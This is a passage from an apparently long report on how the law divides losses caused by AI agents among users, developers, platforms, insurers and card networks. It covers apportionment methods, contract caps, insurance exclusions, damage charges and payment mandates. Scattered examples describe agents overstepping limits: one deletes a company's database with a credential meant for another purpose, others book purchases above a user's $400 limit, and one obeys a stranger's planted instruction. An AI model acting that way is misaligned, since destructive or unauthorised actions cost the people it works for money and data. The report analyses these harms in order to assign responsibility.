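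English courts use joint and several liability, but American states vary a great deal. In Texas, a defendant is normally liable for the others' shares only if it was more than 50% at fault, so this user would recover $30,000. California keeps joint and several liability for financial losses but not for pain and suffering, so the user would recover $70,000. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law from 1977, divides the missing share among the remaining parties.

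### Contribution claims

A defendant that pays more than its share can usually bring a contribution claim against the others. Suppose all the companies are solvent and the user collects the full $70,000 from the cloud provider. The cloud provider can then claim $40,000 from the agent company and $10,000 from the model developer, so it bears only its own $20,000 share. If the agent company is insolvent, a court could divide the missing $40,000 between the other two in proportion to their fault. The cloud provider would then pay about $46,667 in total and the model developer about $23,333.

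In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets the court order whatever contribution is "just and equitable". A claim for contribution must normally be brought within two years of the judgment or settlement, so a company that pays a victim should look for the other parties' logs quickly. If the victim had agreed to cap a company's liability before the damage, the cap also limits what that company must contribute, which could matter a lot for agents. If this user's contract with the cloud provider had capped claims at $1,000, an agent company that paid the user in full could recover no more than $1,000 from the cloud provider.

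Settlements complicate the division. Suppose the model developer, whose share of the loss is $10,000, pays the user $5,000 to leave the case. Some American courts subtract the amount paid, so the other two parties still owe $65,000. Others subtract the developer's share, so the other two owe $60,000 and the user loses the $5,000 difference. The US Supreme Court chose the second method for maritime cases in *McDermott v AmClyde* (1994). That method gives claimants a good reason to find out what a party did before they settle with it.

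### Claimants who are mostly at fault

In some places a claimant with too large a share of the fault recovers nothing. The table shows how much of the $100,000 loss the user would recover if every defendant could pay.

| Rule | Examples | User 30% at fault | User 50% at fault | User 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages fall in proportion | California, New York | $70,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
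| No recovery above 50% | Texas, Illinois | $70,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| No recovery at 50% or above | Georgia, Colorado | $70,000 | $0 | $0 |
| No recovery with any fault | Maryland, Virginia | $0 | $0 | $0 |

English courts reduce damages by whatever amount they think fair, with no fixed cut-off. Texas has one, and raising the user's share of fault from 50% to 51% would cost the user $50,000. No investigation of an agent run can measure fault to within one percentage point, so cut-offs like this give the parties a strong reason to fight over small differences in fault.

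Recovery also depends on whose fault the court compares with the user's. Most states that have a cut-off use the defendants' combined fault, but Wisconsin compares the user with each defendant separately. This user's 30% is more than the model developer's 10% and the cloud provider's 20%, so under Wisconsin's rule the user could recover only from the agent company, and would get nothing if that company was insolvent. Wisconsin's rule is badly suited to agents, because a loss that passes through many suppliers may leave each with a smaller share than the user.

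When a user sues several suppliers over harm caused by an AI agent, the number of suppliers should not reduce the user's share of the blame. In *Fitzgerald v Lane* (1989), two cars hit a man who had walked onto a crossing against the lights. The trial judge thought all three people equally to blame and awarded the man two-thirds of his loss. The House of Lords held that a court should first compare the claimant's conduct with that of the defendants as a whole, and he received half.

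### Setting shares by the cost of precautions

One way to set the percentages is to use the Learned Hand test to decide which precautions were worth the burden of taking them. The test comes from *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a dispute over a barge that broke loose and sank with nobody aboard.

Suppose each agent run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $100,000 loss. The expected loss is *P* × *L* = $1 a run. An automatic gate that costs five cents a run is worth having even if it prevents the loss only a tenth of the time. A four-dollar manual check of every run would cost more than it saves, even if it never failed.

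The answer can change if the check applies only to dangerous actions. If one run in 500 involves a deletion, and all the risk comes from those runs, each of them has a 1 in 200 chance of a loss. The expected loss in such a run is $500, so the $4 check is easily worth it. A company that says human review is too expensive should have to explain why it could not limit review to deletions.

When several parties could have prevented a harm, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi would look for the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. In the PocketOS case, there is a good argument that this was Railway. It already delayed deletions made in its dashboard, and it extended the delay to the older route within days of the incident. US federal courts do not let a claimant use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, but they may admit it to show that the repair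 was feasible if the defendant disputes that. The rule would not exclude the dashboard delay, which existed before the incident.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed how liability affects precautions when both injurers and victims can take care. If the agent company always paid the full loss, users would have less reason to protect their credentials. A negligence rule can in theory lead both sides to take sensible precautions, but only if courts set the standard of care correctly. Shavell also showed why insolvency weakens deterrence. An agent company with only $2,000 to lose would expect to pay two cents a run in damages, however large the victim's loss, so it would save money by leaving out the five-cent gate.

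The Hand formula identifies which precautions were worth taking, but not what percentage of the loss each party should bear. A court could divide the loss in proportion to the saving each party passed up. Suppose the user could have removed the credential for 50 cents a run. The agent company passed up a saving of 95 cents and the user one of 50 cents, so their shares would be about 66% and 34%. But if either precaution alone would have prevented the loss, only the cheaper one was worth taking, and the user's 34% is hard to justify.

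This approach ignores intention and fairness. It treats a dollar lost by a small rental firm the same as a dollar lost by Anthropic. It also needs a probability that may be very hard to measure. A company would need about 300,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1 in 100,000, and a user could never run that test.

### Setting shares with the Shapley value

The Shapley value divides a loss according to how much each party's failing added to it. Suppose a missing gate alone causes $60 of harm, a vague instruction alone causes none, and the two together cause $100.

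| Order in which the failings are added | Missing gate adds | Vague instruction adds |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, then instruction | $60 | $40 |
| Instruction, then gate | $100 | $0 |
| Average | $80 | $20 |

The agent company that left out the gate would bear $80, and the user who gave the instruction $20. With more than two parties, the calculation averages over every possible order. If *N* is the set of *n* failings and *v*(*S*) is the harm that a group of failings *S* causes, the share of failing *i* is

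*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every group *S* that does not include *i*. The shares always add up to the whole loss. The method also handles the case of two agents that leak the same client list, where the but-for test blames neither. Either leak alone causes the full harm, so each adds everything when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, and the suppliers pay half each.

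The result depends on how much harm would have occurred in hypothetical cases. If the vague instruction alone would have caused $30 of harm instead of none, the shares would be $65 and $35. Replaying the run can provide estimates of these amounts, but they are often rough.

The larger problem is that the Shapley value doesn't account for whether anyone did anything wrong. In the case of the plumber's invoice, it would assign part of the loss to the bank for rejecting a badly formatted number, since the overpayment depended on that rejection. It also doesn't account for what the precautions would have cost. The shares also depend on how finely an investigator divides the failings. If a missing gate and a vague instruction were both necessary for the harm, each side pays half. If the investigator splits the missing gate into "no warning" and "no approval button" and treats both as necessary,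 the agent company pays two-thirds.

It therefore seems sensible to decide who was careless by looking at the cost of precautions, and then use the Shapley value to divide the loss among only the careless parties, which would exclude those that acted reasonably, as the bank did. The problem of how to count failings would remain, but treating each company's failings as one would reduce it.

### How courts choose percentages

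Judges and juries do not normally use either calculation. English courts consider how blameworthy each party was and how much its conduct contributed to the damage. The American Law Institute's summary of the law lists similar factors and also includes each person's awareness of the risk.

Apportionment can be very imprecise. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a car in Scotland hit a 13-year-old girl who had stepped out from behind a school minibus. The trial judge found her 90% responsible, the appeal court said 70%, and the UK Supreme Court decided on 50%, by three votes to two. That accident was much simpler than a failure across four technology companies.

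The closest American example of a jury dividing fault between a user and the maker of an automated system is *Benavides v Tesla* (2025), which Haykel notes was the first case in which a US jury found a manufacturer liable for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. A driver using Autopilot had taken his eyes off the road, and the car killed one person and badly injured another. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, but the jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against it, so the division of fault determined less than a fifth of what Tesla owed.

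That split is a weak guide to agents because a driver is supposed to watch the road, while many users buy an agent so they do not have to supervise it.

### How contracts move the loss between businesses

The companies behind an agent usually have contracts with one another, which can greatly change who finally bears the loss. Suppose the rental firm in the example loses $100,000 and recovers all of it from the agent company. Based on the fault shares, the agent company could then reclaim $30,000 from the user, $10,000 from the model developer and $20,000 from the cloud provider. Three kinds of contract term could change these amounts.

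- A **cap** limits how much one business can claim from another. If the model developer's contract caps its liability to the agent company at $4,000 and the cap covers contribution claims, the agent company loses $6,000 of its $10,000.
- An **indemnity** is a promise to cover another party's loss. If the user, a business, agreed to indemnify the agent company against all claims arising from its use of the agent, the user may have to pay the agent company's own $40,000 share as well. The user's total would rise from $30,000 to $70,000.
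- A **warranty** is a promise about the product, for example that the agent will always ask before deleting data. If the promise is false, the buyer can claim without proving carelessness, though many contracts limit the remedy to a refund.

The indemnity has the largest effect here, and it puts most of the loss on the user, who perhaps knows the least about how the agent works. It could also give the agent company less reason to build a gate. But the indemnity protects the company only as far as the user can pay, so the company must bear the loss if the user goes bankrupt.

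Courts do not enforce every contractual limit on liability. Under England's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that limits its liability for negligence or relies on its own standard terms generally has to show that the limit is reasonable. It cannot limit liability for death or injury caused by negligence. American courts enforce most caps between businesses, but often not against gross negligence. In *Sommer v Federal Signal* (1992), a fire alarm company had ignored signals from a Manhattan skyscraper, and New York's highest court held that it could not rely on its contractual limits if it had been grossly negligent. A company that knew its AI agent had deleted other customers' databases and did nothing might also lose its cap.

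None of these terms binds the rental firm, because people cannot sign away the rights of someone outside their contract. The firm can sue any company that owes it a legal duty, whatever those companies have agreed among themselves. Its own contract with the user, however, may well include a cap.

The injured user is in a weaker position than the rental firm because the user has accepted its suppliers' terms. If the agent company and the cloud provider had each capped their liability to the user at $1,000, and the model developer's terms did not apply, the user would recover $12,000 under several liability instead of $70,000. For businesses that use agents, these caps may matter more than any finding of fault. Consumers have more legal protection against such terms.

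### Insurance exclusions for generative AI

Insurance can cover losses that a contract does not cover or a defendant cannot pay. An insurer that compensates the user can usually take over the user's claims and pursue the careless companies itself. Liability insurance also protects victims when a company at fault is insolvent, because the insurer pays that company's share. But as of 2026, many insurers are deciding whether to cover losses caused by AI at all.

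Most American insurers build their policies from standard forms. In January 2026, the body that writes many of them introduced three exclusions for general liability insurance, which covers injury, property damage and some claims such as defamation. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

| Form | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
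|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage, under cover for a company's products and finished work |

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI broadly, as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". An agent built on a language model fits this definition even when it causes harm by turning off a boiler. If a property manager's agent let the pipes freeze and flooded the flat below, an insurer using CG 40 47 would have a strong argument for refusing to pay. The manager could reply that American courts tend to read ambiguous exclusions against the insurer.

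These exclusions would have made little difference to PocketOS. Standard general liability policies do not treat electronic data as tangible property, so they probably would not have covered the deletion anyway. The exclusions matter more to companies whose agents control equipment or publish text.

The forms are also optional. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, they let insurers exclude the risk. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, expects rapid adoption in most types of policy but acknowledges that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk, since a policy that excludes AI is less attractive to buyers.

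Some other exclusions are much broader. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It applies even to claims that a business failed to notice AI-generated content from someone else. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes an exclusion for claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use of generative artificial intelligence". Read literally, this could remove cover for a claim against an accountant who used AI only to tidy up an email. Dubose and Van Houten practise in insurance recovery, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but the wording they quote supports their concern.

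### Cyber cover and new policies for AI

Cyber insurers were generally clarifying how existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). QBE, for example, still covers an ordinary cyber incident if AI led to it.

Most cyber policies are written for security events, such as break-ins. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, uses PocketOS as the example. When a company's own agent deletes its records with a valid credential, there is no attacker, and the policy may not apply. He wrongly describes the backups as lost, though he was writing months after Railway had recovered the data. His point about coverage does not depend on that error. The agent's use of a credential meant for another purpose might count as unauthorised access,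 but an insurer could answer that the credential belonged to the company and gave the necessary permission.

Even insurance that expressly covers AI may have a low limit. Salangsang gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays only $500,000 on an AI claim. That would be enough for the hypothetical $100,000 loss, but not for a deletion that stopped hundreds of businesses from trading.

Several firms sell AI insurance. Claims Journal names Armilla AI, Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL, whose cover includes underperforming models, false output and intellectual property infringement. A business buying it for an agent should ask whether "underperformance" includes an agent that works normally but takes a harmful step. Some insurers may decide that cyber policies don't cover a costly decision by an agent working as designed, so a business with only an ordinary cyber policy could be uninsured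 for the loss.

The insurer AXA XL has pointed out that AI losses may involve several kinds of policy. Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, reports that AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four scenarios, including a data breach and a faulty output that harms a third party, but did not specify which policy would cover each. Many policies do not mention AI, and Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports a warning that this could lead to disputes. The law firm Fenwick points out that policies were similarly silent on cyber risk before insurers introduced exclusions and separate cyber policies.

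### What insurers expect

Insurers expect more AI claims but have little data on those caused by agents. In November 2026, Allianz Commercial warned that confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure because losses are hidden within cyber, directors' and liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*). This is plausible because a claims handler might record an agent's mistaken payment as an error by the business. It also means that nobody can price the risk with much confidence from current claims figures.

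Other figures are about different risks. The broker Gallagher counted a 978% increase in AI-related lawsuits between 2021 and 2025, according to Insurance Journal. But the largest categories included patents, copyright and privacy, and a small starting number can make a percentage increase look large. The broker Aon forecast that nearly 20% of cyberattacks would involve generative AI by 2027, which concerns criminals using AI more than agents making mistakes while working for their users.

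Writing for the broker Lockton, Snape (2026) warns in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* that autonomous transactions by agents could lead insurers to assess and price risks differently as human safeguards become less effective. For instance, an insurer might charge less if an agent needs approval for large payments and keeps a full record of its actions. That would give deployers a financial reason to keep good logs before any dispute arises.

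Insurers worry most about many losses happening at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each pay $50 a year to insure against a $40,000 loss with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. If the failures are independent, the insurer collects $500,000 and expects ten claims totaling $400,000. If the businesses all use the same model and a faulty update affects them all, the claims total $400 million. An Aon executive told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a single loss of that size but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error, according to Salangsang. Some insurers therefore exclude events in which one AI failure harms many customers.

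Such exclusions are understandable, but they remove cover when an agent company is most likely to go bankrupt. In England, the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 lets a victim claim directly against an insolvent company's insurer, but the insurer can still rely on the policy's exclusions. Under several liability, the user in the $100,000 example would recover $70,000 if the insolvent agent company's policy covered the deletion and $30,000 if it did not.

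## Charging users for damage without going to court

Dividing fault among several companies makes sense for a $100,000 loss, but most mistakes by a consumer's agent, such as a duplicate order or an overpriced hotel, cost far less. Suppose a user tells an agent to spend no more than $400 on a hotel, and it makes a non-refundable booking for $640. The user has a good argument against the company that supplied the agent, but $240 is hardly worth suing over.

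Filing a $240 small claim in California costs $30. If the user also spends ten hours on the case and values each hour at $20, suing costs $230. With a 60% chance of winning back the $240 and the fee, the expected recovery is $162, so the user would lose $68 on average by suing.

Suing over a small sum makes just as little sense for a business that wants money from a user. A gym that loses £15 because somebody's agent cancelled a booking will not go to court over it. Some platforms instead use a damage charge, which their terms let them take from a user, without a court ruling, for damage they attribute to that user. This is quick and cheap, but the platform decides a dispute in which it often has a financial interest. Car rental firms have the longest experience with these charges.

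### How car rental and car sharing firms charge

Zipcar rents out its own cars by the hour, Turo lets private owners ("hosts") rent out theirs, and Hertz is a conventional rental company.

| Step | Zipcar | Turo | Hertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Driving licence and driving record | Driving licence and Turo's approval | Driving licence and payment card |
| Condition beforehand | Member inspects the car and reports damage | Guest uploads photographs | Employee's inspection or automated scan |
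| Reporting damage | Member reports an incident immediately | Host normally reports within 24 hours of the trip | Hertz may send a bill after the renter has left |
| Cap on damage to the car | $2,500 per incident | $0, $500 or $3,000, depending on the plan | Depends on the waiver the renter buys |
| Payment | Stored card | Deposit of $500 or $3,000 from the stored card | Bill to the renter |
| Appeal | Court | Turo, then small claims court or arbitration | Chatbot, then staff |

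Under its membership contract, Zipcar (2025) holds a member responsible for damage during a reservation even if a stranger or the weather caused it. Its help page gives hail and falling trees as examples. Turo's *Protection plans*, updated in June 2026, makes the guest responsible "regardless of who is found to be at fault". Both companies thus impose strict liability by contract but cap it.

The caps have exceptions. A Zipcar member who breaks the contract, for example by letting a non-member drive, may owe the full cost. A Turo guest who breaks the rules can owe up to the value of the car, and Turo's caps never cover damage to the interior. A guest who declines protection has no cap. Turo also takes its deposit when somebody reports damage, before anyone has settled the final cost, and refunds the difference later. This protects the host if the guest's card stops working, but an innocent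 guest goes without the money until the refund.

Getaround, another car sharing company, closed its US business in 2025 but still operates in Europe, where drivers can pay extra to reduce their excess.

The main weakness in all these systems is how they handle damage that was there before the trip. Zipcar's *Rules of Vehicle Use* for the UK (a market it announced in December 2025 it was leaving) held drivers responsible for any problem they had not reported before setting off, and added an administration fee of £30, or £50 if a third party was involved. A driver who missed a scratch in a dark car park would have had to pay for it. Zipcar's rule for New York is fairer. The company must provide a repair estimate, and the member owes the fee only if it is proven that the damage happened during the reservation.

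Zipcar also exempts disputes over vehicle damage from its arbitration clause, so a member can go to court. But disputes under the contract must go to courts in Massachusetts, so this right is of little use to a member in Seattle disputing a $300 bill.

These terms mostly concern damage to the car. If the driver injures someone, the Graves Amendment, a 2005 federal law, stops states from holding a rental firm liable merely because it owns the vehicle. The protection applies only if the firm is in the business of renting vehicles and was not negligent, so a firm that rented out a car with worn brakes could still be liable. A New York court applied the law to Zipcar in *Minto v Zipcar* (2010). States can still require insurance, and both Zipcar and Turo provide third-party cover up to the state minimum, with conditions. An injured pedestrian therefore normally has an insurer to claim against,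 even though the rental firm is protected.

### Hertz's automated damage scanners

Hertz began installing scanners at American airports in late 2024. They photograph each car before and after a rental, and software from the company UVeye compares the images. Three bills from 2025 show how the charges worked.

| Damage | Repair | Fees | Total | What Hertz offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dent | $80 | $115 | $195 | $130 if the renter paid within a day |
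| A scuffed wheel | $250 | $190 | $440 | $52 off within two days, or $32.50 off within a week |
| Two small dents | $160 | $190 | $350 | A full waiver, after publicity |

US senator Blumenthal (2025) describes the first bill in a letter to Hertz and says that neither the renter nor a Hertz employee had seen any damage. *This Is What Happens When Hertz's AI Scanner Finds Damage* (Ismail, 2025) reported the second, and Frommer's breaks down the amount. The third renter, Adam Foley, told CBS News that he thought the charges would still stand without national news coverage (*Behind the controversial AI tech used to inspect rental vehicles for damages*).

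The discounts pressured renters to pay before anyone had considered their objections. The renter with the scuffed wheel could not get adequate help from the chatbot, so he emailed and was told to expect a reply within ten business days, by which time the discount would have expired.

Hertz was apparently the only American rental company that billed customers without a human first reviewing the scan, according to a letter from a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee (2025). Hertz has said that staff review a report if the customer disputes it, which helps only customers who object (The Korea Daily, *Hertz Customers Charged AI-Detected Damage Fees at U.S. Airports*). Sixt also uses UVeye's scanners but has people check the results before it bills anyone (Mexico Business News, *Hertz Uses AI for Car Checks Amid Scrutiny and Disputes*). Even so, Sixt's system reportedly flagged old scratches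 as new because the lighting differed between pickup and return (Live and Let's Fly, *AI Rental Car Scans Produce Questionable Reports, Real Bills*).

Hertz defends the scanners as more objective than inspections by employees, and it told CBS News that more than 97% of over 675,000 scanned rentals showed no billable damage. This figure measures how often Hertz bills renters, so many of the bills could still be wrong. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 cars come back with new damage and the scanner catches 192 of them, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,800 undamaged cars, producing 98 false bills. Hertz would then bill 2.9% of renters, which fits its figure, and about a third of those bills would be mistaken.

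UVeye claims 96% accuracy, but Carscoops' *This Michigan Dealer Group Will Scan Your Car For Free With AI* (2026) notes that the company's announcement does not explain how it calculated this figure. UVeye cautions that its findings should assist a qualified technician, not replace one. It has also advertised that its scanners capture six times as much damage by value as manual checks, which gives rental companies a financial reason to use them, apart from any concern for fairness.

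Having a person review every bill would have been cheap. If under 3% of 675,000 rentals led to a bill, Hertz sent at most about 20,000 bills. At $10 per review, checking them all would have cost around $200,000, or 30 cents per rental, while the fees on a single bill came to $115 or more.

The political response has been weak. Blumenthal asked Hertz for its error rates and the number of appeals by September 2025, and the House subcommittee asked for a briefing. Neither request settled whether the charges were lawful. In April 2026 a congressional candidate called on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate. Auto Rental News' *Why Is JFK's Grandson Interested In Your Rental Fleets?* (2026) reports that the call had produced no action, and that the FTC would not disclose whether it was investigating.

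*AI Can Supply The Damage Data, But Operators Must Apply The Judgments* (Romjue, 2026) describes a trade show panel in May as the industry's first open discussion of setting its own standards. A checklist in Auto Rental News rightly calls the distinction between old and new damage "the heart of fairness", but following the checklist is voluntary.

### Airbnb and altered photographs

Airbnb's process relies more on evidence from one party. Under its usual rules, a host has 14 days after checkout to request money for damage, and the guest then has 24 hours to pay or object before the host can ask Airbnb to decide. Airbnb may then charge the guest or compensate the host under its own protection programme. Airbnb's *Legal terms* also describe optional insurance for guests on eligible US trips who accidentally damage a host's property.

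In August 2025 the Guardian reported on a London student whose Airbnb host in Manhattan had claimed more than £12,000 for damage. She noticed that a crack in a coffee table looked different in two of the host's photographs and argued that somebody had altered them digitally. Airbnb initially told her to pay about £5,300. After the newspaper asked questions, Airbnb accepted her appeal and eventually refunded the roughly £4,300 she had paid for her stay.

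A rental company at least photographs cars with its own equipment, although it profits from the damage charges. An Airbnb host can both supply the photographs and receive the money. Image generators have made this much riskier because they can produce a convincing picture of a broken table in seconds. Screenshots of what an agent did are just as easy to fake. A decision-maker should therefore prefer records that a neutral party received at the time over anything one side produces after a dispute has begun.

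### When a card payment counts as authorised

A user whose agent books a $640 hotel room might dispute the charge with the bank before complaining to the agent's provider. US law limits a credit card holder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. For a lost or stolen debit card, the limit is $50 if the customer reports the loss within two business days of discovering it and $500 after that. The customer's losses can be unlimited if they do not report unauthorised transfers within 60 days of the transfers appearing on a statement.

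A credit card payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Martin v American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama court held that the $50 limit on liability for unauthorised use did not apply, because the cardholder had voluntarily handed over the card. A user who gives an agent a card and a $400 limit is in much the same position.

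The result is the same under the official guidance on debit cards. If a customer gives someone access to an account and that person exceeds the agreed limits, the customer is fully liable until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission. Both rules were written with human borrowers in mind. A user could argue that software is not a "person" who can hold authority, but a bank could reply that the payment was then the user's own. A user has a better argument if the agent obeyed a stranger's planted instruction, since the stranger never had permission to use the card.

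The user could also ask for a chargeback, in which the bank takes a payment back from the merchant, who can contest it with evidence. Card networks designed chargebacks for problems such as stolen cards and goods that never arrive. The Green Sheet's *Why agentic commerce is creating a new category of dispute* describes a case that fits none of the usual categories. The card is genuine, the merchant may have done nothing wrong and the agent may have acted as authorised, but the customer did not want the purchase.

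TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* gives an example from the law firm Goodwin. An agent books a flight on the right route, within budget and from an approved seller, but with a one-hour connection in which the traveller must clear customs and recheck their bags. The ticket is useless, but the airline supplied what the agent ordered.

### What a signed mandate proves

Several companies are building better evidence into payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed digital statements called mandates, a specialised form of delegation credential. The first published version had two main kinds of mandate for recording what the user wanted.

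- A **cart mandate** covers a purchase the user approves on the spot. It records the exact items and price.
- An **intent mandate** covers a purchase the agent makes while the user is away. It records conditions, such as a maximum price and a deadline.

A third kind, the payment mandate, tells the card network and the bank that an agent was involved.

A valid signature proves that somebody with the user's key signed those exact words and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the user understood them or that the purchase was a sensible way to carry them out. For the hotel booking, an intent mandate with a $400 maximum would be excellent evidence for the user. A cart mandate for $640 would be strong evidence against the user, unless the screen had shown a different price. Neither kind of mandate would help the traveller with the one-hour connection.

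Mastercard's *Agentic Commerce* describes "Agentic Tokens", digital credentials that let an agent pay within the permissions and limits the cardholder has set. If the payment system enforces those limits, it blocks any payment that exceeds them, so the user doesn't have to dispute the charge afterward.

TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* found no place for a mandate's contents in the payment networks' public dispute guides, and no dispute code specific to agents. A user could therefore hold signed proof of a $400 limit but have no standard way to submit it.

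### Who pays under the card networks' rules

Visa has gone furthest in writing rules for agents. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that the company released a framework on 18 April 2026. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* says that Visa's rulebook now requires identity verification and a special payment token for agent transactions, while Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents as of April.

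Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* reports that Visa's October 2026 rules make the cardholder responsible for the actions of a registered agent provider. TinyFish quotes the rules' wording: "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Visa's rules bind banks and merchants directly and reach cardholders mainly through their bank agreements, so they cannot remove the $50 limit Congress set on cardholders' liability for unauthorised payments. But a payment by an agent the cardholder chose will often count as authorised, and the limit then doesn't apply.

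Merchants can also bear the loss. Chargeflow says a disputed agent purchase follows the ordinary rules for online payments, so the merchant pays unless it wins the dispute or an authenticated payment shifts liability for fraud to the card issuer. Chargeflow sells chargeback protection to merchants, so it has a reason to emphasise their risk, but its account is consistent with the lack of a separate procedure for disputing agent purchases.

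| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief used the card details | Merchant or card issuer, apart from up to $50 for a US credit card holder |
| The merchant sent the wrong item | Merchant |
| The merchant cannot show that the user's agent placed the order | Merchant |
| A registered agent bought something unwanted within its limits | Cardholder |
| A registered agent exceeded the user's limit | Cardholder under Visa's rule; American Express has promised to protect eligible customers |

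Chargeflow found no card network rule that makes the agent's provider liable, even if its software caused the mistake. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* likewise describes the division of liability between merchant, card issuer and agent platform as largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond simple fraud. Britain may change its rules. The Treasury closed a consultation on payments by agents on 6 October 2026 but had published no response by mid-November, according to Chargeflow.

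### What the agent providers' terms say

Visa's October rules give agent platforms some duties, but no network rule makes a provider liable for its agent's mistakes, so users depend on their contracts with providers. The main companies' 2025 US consumer terms all put most of the risk on the user. Anthropic's terms made users responsible for both their instructions and the actions its services took. OpenAI's terms told users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, which is reasonable for a draft letter but difficult when an agent makes a payment overnight.

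All four companies also capped their own liability. The table applies those caps to a user who pays $20 a month.

| Company | Cap in its 2025 US terms | After one month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $100 | $240 |
| Anthropic | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $100 | $120 |
| Google | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | $200 | $240 |
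| Meta | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $100 | $240 |

A user who had subscribed for a year could in theory recover the whole $240 overspend from three of these companies, but would first have to show that the company was liable. The companies revise their terms often, so a user should save the version in force on the day of the run.

European and British law limits such terms. Under the EU's Unfair Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The Directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when a business performs its contract badly. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a similar test. It also requires businesses to provide services with reasonable care and skill, and bars them from capping their liability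 for failing to do so below the price the consumer paid.

A term that makes users responsible for every action would probably survive this test when an agent did exactly what the user asked. The term looks unfair if it makes a consumer pay for a step that broke an express limit, since the provider chose how the agent would handle that limit and the consumer could not negotiate. The caps are harder to predict because they meet the UK's minimum in most cases, but a court could still find $100 unfairly low for an agent that the provider encouraged people to connect to their bank accounts.

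American users have less protection. Courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, but usually only if both the bargaining process and the term itself were seriously unfair. They often uphold ordinary liability caps. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit, who expect courts to scrutinise disclaimers by a company that controlled the agent in practice.

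The same laws would apply to a damage charge. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who overstayed in a free car park by almost an hour. The company had a legitimate reason to keep spaces available, its signs were prominent, and the sum was not excessive. A booking site might similarly defend a modest, clearly displayed charge for agents that block places other customers could book. The comparison is imperfect, because a user may not know what the agent is doing, whereas Mr Beavis could have checked the time.

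European data protection law also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects, and generally gives people a right to human intervention. Whether a $195 bill is significant enough is debatable, but a company that automatically charged $3,000 to someone's card would have difficulty arguing that the effect was trivial.

### Where the comparison with cars fails

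Making a driver pay for damage without proof of fault is fairly reasonable, because the driver can steer, slow down or stop. The user of an agent may be asleep when it acts and may never see the step that causes the damage, so a charge that ignores fault would make users pay for decisions they could not have influenced.

Turo, a car-rental marketplace, charges guests for a collision regardless of who was at fault, but charges them for a mechanical breakdown only if their neglect or abuse caused it. An agent that ignores a $400 limit is much more like a car with faulty brakes than a careless driver, so a provider that charged the user for that mistake would be billing them for a defect in its own product.

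The Graves Amendment is also a poor model for agents. It protects rental firms because someone else is driving, and only if the firm was not negligent. An agent's provider supplies the system that carries out the task, so it has a much weaker claim to similar protection. Agents also lack the compulsory insurance that makes the Amendment tolerable for accident victims.

Damage to a car is also limited to roughly the car's value, whereas a user's agent can make a hundred purchases in an hour. Usually only one person drives the car between inspections, but several people and agents may change the same calendar or database at once, so comparing it before and after shows what changed but not who changed it.

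Some user choices do resemble driving. It is fair to charge users for the disruption if they tell an agent to book every court at a tennis club, or ignore repeated warnings that it is cancelling other people's bookings.

### A fair procedure for agents

Suppose a booking site wants to charge a user £15 because the user's agent cancelled another customer's class. A fair procedure would have six parts, most of which address failures in the systems described above.

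1. **A snapshot before and after.** The site saves the state of the booking before the agent touches it and again afterwards, and links the change to the agent's tool call. It lodges a hash of each snapshot outside its own control, so neither side can produce altered evidence later.
2. **Prompt notice.** The site tells the user and the agent's provider within a few days, while someone may still be able to reverse the cancellation. The user gets at least 14 days to reply, and no discount expires during that time.
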